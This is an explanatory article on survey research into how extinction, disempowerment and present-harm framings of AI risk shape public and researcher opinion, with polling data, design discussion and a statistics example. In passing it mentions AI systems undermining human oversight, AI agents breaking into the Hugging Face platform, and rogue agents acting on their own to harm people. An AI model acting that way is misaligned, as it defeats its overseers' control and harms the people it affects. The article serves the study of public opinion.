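# Survey experiments comparing extinction, disempowerment and present-harm framings of AI risk

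## What are the three framings, and how can a survey compare them?

Political scientists, polling firms and campaign groups study how people respond to different framings of AI risk, meaning different ways of describing the danger from artificial intelligence. They mostly use online surveys. They want to know whether a warning makes people more worried, whether it increases support for regulation, and whether alarm about one danger reduces concern about another.

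Much of this research responds to a public dispute. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics object that such talk suits the technology companies and draws attention away from damage AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call the second claim the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

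### The three framings

An extinction framing describes AI as something that could kill all or nearly all humans, for example, "Advanced AI could wipe out the human race." In a disempowerment framing, also called loss of control, humans permanently lose control over AI or their own future, whether or not they die. An example is "AI systems could take the big decisions out of human hands, and people would never get them back." A present-harm framing focuses on harms already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, bias, misinformation or harm to children. A survey might use the sentence "Companies are already using AI to replace young workers."

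The framings are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve "loss of control" for severe scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This is slightly wider than permanent disempowerment, because it includes losses that people could in principle reverse. They also separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control. Survey questions about "losing control" rarely specify which kind. Losing control also doesn't have to end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists outcomes that run from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity.

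Many studies group extinction and permanent disempowerment as existential risk. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answer is a version of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a disaster. An answer of 30% doesn't show whether the person was thinking mostly of extinction or mostly of disempowerment.

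The framings usually differ in several respects at once.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Present harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | All or nearly all humans die | Humans lose control for good but may survive | From an unfair decision to a child's death |
| Time horizon | Future, often with no date | Future, sudden or gradual | Now or within a few years |
| Probability | Disputed | Disputed | Some harms documented, their scale often disputed |
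| Cause | Usually AI far more capable than today's, sometimes human misuse | AI that evades oversight, or people who hand over decisions | Existing products and the firms that deploy them |
| Personal closeness | Affects everyone, resembles nothing anyone has lived through | Abstract for most people | Often easy to picture in one's own family or workplace |

Campaigners give the last row considerable weight. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience, and that reminders of death make them defensive. A parent, for example, can imagine a child in distress over a chatbot much more easily than a machine takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they borrowed these mechanisms from other areas of psychology and have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms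 apply to AI.

This bundling limits what a comparison can prove. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) formalize the problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Suppose researchers tell half their respondents that a country is a democracy and the other half that it is not, then ask everyone whether to attack it. The first half will also tend to assume that the country is in Europe, so a difference in the answers need not come from democracy itself. The comparison isolates one feature only if each respondent would hold the same beliefs about all the background features after reading either version, a condition that Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence. AI framings easily violate this condition. A reader of the extinction sentence may picture a more powerful machine and a later, less likely harm than a reader of the job-loss sentence does.

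Researchers can write the same date and cause into both versions, which helps with those details and closely related ones, but not with others. They can also run a placebo test by asking both groups when they imagine the harm arriving and checking whether the answers differ when they should not. A campaigner who only wants to know which of two leaflets works better can ignore the problem, because the campaigner will send out the whole leaflet, with everything it suggests. The problem matters when someone concludes that a particular feature, such as severity or distance in time, explains the gap.

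### The designs

In an opinion poll, everyone answers the same questions. The result is a level, such as the share of adults in a given month who call extinction likely, and it doesn't show how a message would change that share. Levels also depend on the form of the question. The US polling organisation Pew Research Center warns that the choice, number, wording and order of answer options can all influence answers. Two polls may therefore disagree only because their answer options differ.

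A split-wording experiment measures the effect of wording directly. Researchers divide the sample at random and give each part a different version of a question. Pollsters also call this a split-ballot experiment, the term used in NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024). In an example from Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, half the respondents to a January 2019 survey rated the availability of "jobs" in their area and the other half rated that of "good jobs". Because the assignment is random, the halves are alike on average in age, party and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the wording. Researchers can run the same experiment with "extinction" and "loss of control", but the two halves are then answering questions about different events. If more people agree with the "loss of control" version, they may simply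 think that event is more likely, without the wording having changed anyone's mind.

A randomized message experiment measures how messages change people's minds. Participants are randomly assigned to read different messages, or none, and then all answer the same questions. The treatment effect is the average difference in answers between people who saw a message and a comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi had three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

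The comparison group determines what a survey experiment can measure. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments (2023)* distinguishes passive controls, who receive no information, from active controls, who receive different information. Comparing a message with a passive control shows whether it has any effect, though part of that effect may come from reading about AI at all. An active control shows which of two messages has the larger effect, but if the effects are equal, both messages may have worked or neither may have. Ideally, a study includes both types of control.

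Random assignment cannot compensate for a weak message or for what people already know. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers on governance, warns of "pretreatment," which occurs when the control group has already seen the message in the news. The two groups may then give the same answers even though the message once had an effect. This is a concern for surveys about AI because extinction warnings have been in the press since 2023.

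A before-and-after test asks the same people the same question twice, with a message in between. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran one at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. The audience heard Soares argue for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction, then a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes with counterarguments, then questions from the floor. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. This design shows how each person's answers change, which a comparison of separate groups cannot do. But without a control group, it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of being asked twice and of sensing what the organisers hope to hear. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove, and that people who choose to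 attend such an event are unusual.

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, measures how compelling messages are relative to one another. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question asked them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. Each person therefore saw 60 messages, counting repeats, and each message a little over three times on average. Analysts compute a score for each message from these picks. Forced choices can separate messages that would all get 8 out of 10 on a rating scale. But the scores are only relative, so they don't show whether a message, even the first- or last-ranked one, would persuade people who saw it alone.

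Dial tests come from political campaigning. Participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, to record their approval moment by moment, and a group discussion often follows. The method is good at locating the sentence where an audience's approval starts to fall. However, the groups are usually too small to represent a population, and participants influence each other in the discussion. The opinion-research firm Engagious ran two rounds for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), with conservatives and liberals, and rewrote the script in between. During those weeks, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by AI agents at a platform for sharing AI models, came to light. If the second round had gone differently from the first, either the new script or the news could have been the reason.

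### What the answers measure

Even a well-designed survey has to define "concern", which can mean perceived likelihood (how probable people think an outcome is) or perceived impact (how bad they think it would be). A person can reasonably rate extinction highest on impact and lowest on likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi first asked a single question about what AI "will cause or be capable of causing", realised that it might conflate likelihood with impact, and asked about them separately in their later studies. Their likelihood question covered the next ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should answer "unlikely", so a fixed window can lower the ratings of distant dangers relative to present ones.

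Worry is a feeling and may not closely follow either judgement. Supporting a policy goes a step further, but survey respondents can agree to a new rule without giving anything up. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Someone can favour strict AI laws and still rank AI far below housing or health care when deciding how to vote. Surveys can also measure action. Hoes and Gilardi measured both whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed one. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people may overstate what they would do.

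### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two groups of 1,000. One group reads an extinction message, and the other, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 1 to 10. The mean rating is 6.3 in the message group and 6.0 in the control group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, is 2.5 in both groups.

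The treatment effect is 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3 points. A different random draw of people would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates by how much:

√(2.5²/1,000 + 2.5²/1,000) = √0.0125 ≈ 0.11

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.08 to 0.52, which excludes zero. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 200 people per group and the same means, the interval would have run from −0.19 to 0.79, which is compatible both with no effect and with one more than twice the estimate. Small studies that report no effect often have intervals like this.

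To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation to get the standardized effect size, which here is 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12. Psychologists commonly call 0.2 small, so 0.12 is modest. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the message would be more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

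Suppose a third group of 1,000 reads about job losses and averages 6.2. The effect of the jobs message is 0.2, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.42, which includes zero. The gap between the extinction and jobs messages is only 0.1 point, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.32, so the study provides no good evidence that either is more effective than the other, even though only the extinction message's interval excludes zero. A claim that one framing outperforms another needs a direct comparison between them.

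The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the message had no effect. For the extinction message it is about 0.007, well under the customary threshold of 0.05. But suppose the researchers had asked ten questions and only the answers about concern had shown a gap. If the message had no effect and the questions were independent, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Preregistration guards against choosing which result to emphasize after seeing the data. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public plan that lists their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, so readers can see how many tests there were. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three studies.

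An adjusted p-value corrects for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by that number, so with ten tests 0.007 becomes 0.07, which is above the significance threshold. Other methods are less strict. The estimate is still 0.3 points, but if there were no effect, an estimate that large would be less surprising among ten tests than in a single test. A confidence interval widened to match runs from −0.01 to 0.61. An adjusted p-value of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence for an effect, and it is not evidence that the effect is zero.

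## How worried are people about each kind of risk when simply asked?

In autumn 2026, most Americans polled said they worried about AI threatening human survival, and about as many expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Hardly any said AI decided their vote. Nearly all the recent polling comes from the United States. Several of the highest figures date from September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and within weeks of a public call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The public may therefore have been unusually alarmed at the time.

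### Extinction

The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), which asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Because the wording was "could potentially", respondents could say they were concerned without thinking the threat likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be concerned about it, and someone else may only mean that extinction would be very bad.

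Politico, a US news outlet, asked about the size of the risk instead, in a survey by the London firm Public First. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. These total 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline overstates the result, because a person can rate a risk as moderate without feeling terrified. "Moderate" also doesn't correspond to a specific probability, so one respondent may have had 2% in mind and another 40%.

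Far fewer people call extinction likely. When The Argument, a US magazine, polled registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That was before the summer's incidents, so some of the gap between this figure and the September ones may be a real change in opinion.

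Only asking the same question repeatedly can show with any confidence whether concern has changed. YouGov has periodically asked how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and concern rose during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

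| Poll | What people judged | Sample and dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 1,989 US adults, 20 November 2023 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 2,064 US adults, online, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
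| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US adults, released 30 September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The 2026 figures range from 27% to 73%, but they could all be accurate without anyone having changed their mind between polls. A voter who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible would answer "no" to The Argument, perhaps "moderate" to Politico and "somewhat concerned" to Quinnipiac. Split-wording experiments separately test how much a change of wording shifts answers within a single survey.

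### Who names AI without a prompt?

All these questions suggest to respondents that AI could end humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with public awareness of such dangers, tries to avoid this by asking people to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who lists AI, or something closely related such as robots or computers, as aware of the risk, but excludes "technology" alone as too vague.

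The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory recruited 300 participants through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for studies, and accepted only US residents over 18 who were fluent in English. The post calls the method rough, notes that some participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers are contradictory, and doesn't treat the 34% as very meaningful by itself. It puts more trust in the rise, and suggests that faster AI progress and heavy media coverage of that summer's rogue AI incidents may have caused it.

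If each wave had 300 participants drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, would run from about 3 to 17 points, so the rise would be unlikely to be noise alone. The smaller rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. The post's title also says that the curve is steepening, which is harder to establish and which the author treats as more speculative. At the pace of the previous 20 months, the share would have grown by at most about 5 points since December 2025, which is well inside the interval for the latest rise. Prolific users are also volunteers, whose interest in technology may differ from the public's, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

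The Observatory's question measures which dangers come to mind when someone mentions extinction, so "aware" is a generous label for what it counts. A person who knows the argument for AI extinction well can still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, and some people may list AI third even though they think extinction of any kind is very unlikely. The question is useful mainly because the Observatory has asked it in the same form for almost four years.

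### Losing control

Fewer pollsters ask about humans permanently losing control of AI, and those who do tend to ask about policy or expectations instead of worry. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Respondents could easily agree with this without thinking that human control is actually in danger, so the question doesn't measure how worried they are.

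The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked more directly in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligent AI for them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system, and that 58% opposed companies building it. The 61% figure reflects what voters expect if someone builds superintelligence, but doesn't measure how likely they think that is. The definition may also have influenced their answers, since a machine that outdoes people at strategy and persuasion already sounds hard to control.

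CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse includes both present harms, such as voice-cloning scams, and speculative ones, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic, so this result doesn't show that people are more concerned about present harms. The question compares harm caused by humans with harm caused by autonomous AI, and an extinction framing can involve either.

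Views about the pace of development also depend on the choices offered. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Politico found that 48% favoured pausing development, on the grounds that AI is already good enough, while 31% favoured continuing. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered.

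Answers also differ by party, more on some questions than on others. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is moving too fast, but similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritize human control. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the share answering "almost certain" was the same in both groups. The gap widens when polls measure strong feeling about AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious.

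### Jobs and other present harms

Job loss is the present harm that pollsters ask about most, and large majorities expect it. Gallup (2026) found in its annual survey with Bentley University that 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier.

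Young adults' views have changed most. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share expecting it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pew Research Center, which asked about the next 20 years, found the same pattern between 2024 and June 2026. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, but only from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. These questions cover jobs in the country as a whole, and people can be less worried about their own industry. During 2025, YouGov found that the share who thought AI would cut jobs in their industry fell, even as concern about human extinction rose.

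Expecting job losses is also different from worrying about them. A retired person may expect AI to destroy millions of jobs but feel little personal anxiety, while someone with a mortgage may worry a lot about job losses they think are unlikely. So although 79% foresee fewer jobs and 73% are concerned about survival, these figures don't show that people worry slightly more about jobs. A fair comparison would require asking the same question about both risks, with the same answer scale.

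AP-NORC asked people in a poll how important various aims should be to the government. Roughly 8 in 10 rated protecting US workers highly, and about as many did so for human control of AI. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People can worry about both job loss and losing control of AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job loss, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film about robots that kill people.

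*Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the technology policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made voters choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more. They leaned towards economic disruption. This result is compatible with AP-NORC's near-tie, because a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a ranking.

Other present harms can attract still more concern. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general and found 84% of Americans concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. These questions shared a scale, but the extinction item didn't name AI, so respondents could have been thinking about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. YouGov also ran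 this survey months before the September polls.

Broader measures of unease have changed less than the extinction figures. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center (2026), whose latest survey covered 3,488 adults on 22 to 28 June. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March despite a summer of alarming news. This may be because people think of daily life and the fate of humanity as separate subjects. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may have no reason to change that view after reading about rogue agents.

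### Concern and salience

Despite these majorities, polls suggest that voters did not see AI as a major political issue in 2026. In The Argument's survey, 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Jain's headline that these people "don't care" is too strong, since they could list only two issues and may have chosen others, such as the cost of living or health care.

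Surprisingly, believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues, then only about 2% thought so and put AI in their top two. That is about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, though rounding makes both estimates shaky.

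A 2025 survey in five countries by Seismic, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, also found that AI ranked low among the problems people care about. Seismic tested competing messages in a separate exercise.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a test closer to real behaviour. The week before the vote, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could affect the result. In a post-election poll that month, 1% named AI as what drove their vote. That is far below 73%, even allowing for two limitations. The question is even more demanding than The Argument's, because an issue can influence a voter without being the main reason for the vote. AI can also enter politics under other names. Data centres had become prominent in major races, and a voter angry about layoffs may have told the pollster "the economy".

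Voters sound keener in other polls from the campaign. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In Quinnipiac's survey of all adults, 91% called guardrails very or somewhat important and 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slow development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. But these questions prompt people to think about AI guardrails, which they have to weigh against prices, immigration and everything else when they vote.

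Voters may also struggle to decide which party to support on AI. Quinnipiac asked registered voters which party would handle seven issues better, and 16% offered no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the others. On AI, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In an AP-NORC poll of adults the same month, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. The polls differ in their answer options as well as their samples. Distrust of both parties is easier to express when it is a standard answer than when people have to volunteer that there's no difference. Worried voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to base their vote on it.

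### Why can't a poll show what a framing does?

None of these surveys randomly assigned people to hear different descriptions of the danger, so none can show how a description affects people. High concern about a risk doesn't make that risk a good subject for a persuasive message. If 79% of people already expect AI to reduce jobs, a leaflet about job losses could convince at most the other 21%, though it could still make the 79% care more. In June, 27% of voters called extinction likely, which leaves more people to persuade, but they may also be more resistant, and the poll doesn't show which of these matters more to a campaign.

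Comparing groups within a poll doesn't show whether concern about AI risk causes support for regulation. The Existential Risk Observatory reports from its earlier studies that people who are aware of extinction risk often support far-reaching regulation, such as a government-mandated pause. Awareness could cause that support, but people who distrust technology companies might both notice the warnings and favour strict laws. In that case, making others aware would achieve little. In Politico's results, Harris voters saw more risk than Trump voters and were also more willing to pause AI (58% to 44%), but their politics could account for both answers.

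Trends over time have a similar weakness, because a lot changes between survey waves. Concern among liberals rose 19 points between 2023 and 2026 in YouGov's polling. In that time, AI became far more capable, well-known researchers issued warnings, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and President Trump dismissed the idea of existential risk, which may have made it easier for his opponents to believe. To separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the events they describe, researchers would need a comparison group that lived through the same events but never heard the warnings.

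Polling trends like this can't test the distraction hypothesis, because nobody controlled who heard about which danger. In 2025, YouGov found more people concerned about extinction and fewer expecting AI to cut jobs in their industry, which looks like one fear displacing the other and so seems to support the hypothesis. In 2026, Gallup's figures for expected national job losses rose, as did the Observatory's count of people who name AI as an extinction risk, which seems to contradict it.

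## How much do answers change when "extinction" becomes "loss of control"?

AI researchers gave a catastrophe an average probability about three percentage points higher when the question named loss of control as the cause. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the public, or to have compared extinction and disempowerment as separate outcomes in either group. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences.

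### Three questions for AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and randomly assigned them to different versions of a question about catastrophe. Every version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances". The control version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, new in 2023, repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

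| Version | Year | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |
| Next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

In 2023, answers to the control version averaged 3.2 points higher than answers to the general one (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 5.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The standardized effect size was small, about 0.13. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that the interval ran from −0.6 to 10.2.

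The medians make the effect look much bigger, because the control version's median was double the general version's in both years. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, that share was 47% for the general version and 51% for the control version, so a difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median.

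It is odd that respondents gave the control version the higher probability, because it covers fewer scenarios. A terrorist could use AI to design a deadly virus, for example, without anyone losing control of the AI. Only the general version includes that case, so a consistent person should give it at least as high a probability as the control version.

### Why did the narrower risk seem more likely?

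Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, noticed the oddity in the first results and suggested that it might only reflect different people answering the two questions, and a median close to the divide between 5% and 10% (Grace 2022). That divide explains why the medians are so far apart, but not why the means differ. Having different respondents was a reasonable explanation in 2022, since two random groups always differ a little. It became less convincing a year later, when the same gap appeared in groups at least four times as large.

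An outcome may also be easier to imagine when a question names a specific cause, such as "inability to control" rather than "future AI advances." People sometimes judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. YouGov found a possible example among the US public in April 2023. Before the poll mentioned any particular danger, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. But people may have become more worried as they thought about the subject.

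Some researchers could also have misread the control version. They might have taken "human inability to control" as a given and estimated only the chance of what would follow. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The right answer is 12%, but someone who misread the question this way would say 40%. The published figures can't separate this explanation from the one about imagination. AI Impacts could test it by asking some respondents explicitly how likely it is both that humans will lose control and that a catastrophe will follow. If the gap disappeared, misreading would be the more likely cause.

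The three-point difference is also small compared with other effects in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave a probability for each year on a list, and their answers put the 50% mark 34 years away. Others gave a year for each probability on a list, and their answers put it only 17 years away.

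The question format may also have affected the estimates of catastrophe. Nearly all respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the worst outcome received 9% on average, well below the 16.2% for the general version, even though the five-outcome question required respondents to assume that very powerful AI will exist. Splitting a fixed total five ways may lower each share. But the two means were much closer in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%, so the format is probably not the whole explanation.

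Some changes of wording make little difference. Grace and colleagues showed half of one group a definition of AI safety research that included work on bias in AI models, and showed the other half a definition without it. Both halves gave AI safety research almost exactly the same priority.

### Criticism of the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers after the 2023 survey results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

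The randomized wordings partly address van Erven's objection. The loss-of-control wording names a mechanism, though a vague one, and drew slightly higher estimates, so leaving the mechanism out doesn't seem to have inflated them. The wordings don't address Dietterich's objection, because all of them mention extinction. Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) adds that half the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

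Other critics questioned who had answered. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and speculated that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of the paper that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. According to the *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median estimate was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought. This is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the headline figure, though it doesn't show what AI ethics researchers would have said.

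Low participation is a smaller problem when comparing the wordings. AI Impacts randomly assigned the three versions after people had started the survey, so refusals affected all three groups alike and can't explain why the loss-of-control version drew higher answers. The wording effect could still be different among people who refused.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The *FAQ*, from October 2025, lists the results as "coming soon", but none appear to have been published by December 2026. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general version of the question and still used the 2023 survey for the human answers. The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%, so answers vary far more between researchers than between wordings. The choice of respondents can matter even more.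 Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience a similar question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range even before the talk. They attribute the difference between the audience's and the researchers' answers mainly to who chose to attend, the passage of two years and changes in the wording and answer options.

### Two outcomes in one phrase

The control version gives loss of control as a cause, but the outcome is still either extinction or disempowerment. An answer is therefore only an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

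AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. Its *FAQ* says that nobody knows how much of the estimate is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often express more concern about other dangers than about extinction. The *FAQ* also says the two halves of the phrase may make people think of different causes. If so, asking about each half separately could change the answers in ways the joint question can't reveal.

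Another part of the 2023 survey comes closer to separating them. AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, with false information first, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals seventh, and powerful AI systems reducing humans' role in decisions tenth. Researchers may therefore find a loss of influence less alarming than a sudden disaster. But a reduced role is much milder than permanent disempowerment, and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

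Surveys of the public also include separate questions on extinction and loss of control, but not in a form that allows a fair comparison. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both statements, since the percentages add up to more than 100%. These people may expect humans to destroy themselves with AI that works as intended. Or they may tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise apparent concern about extinction and lower apparent concern about loss of control.

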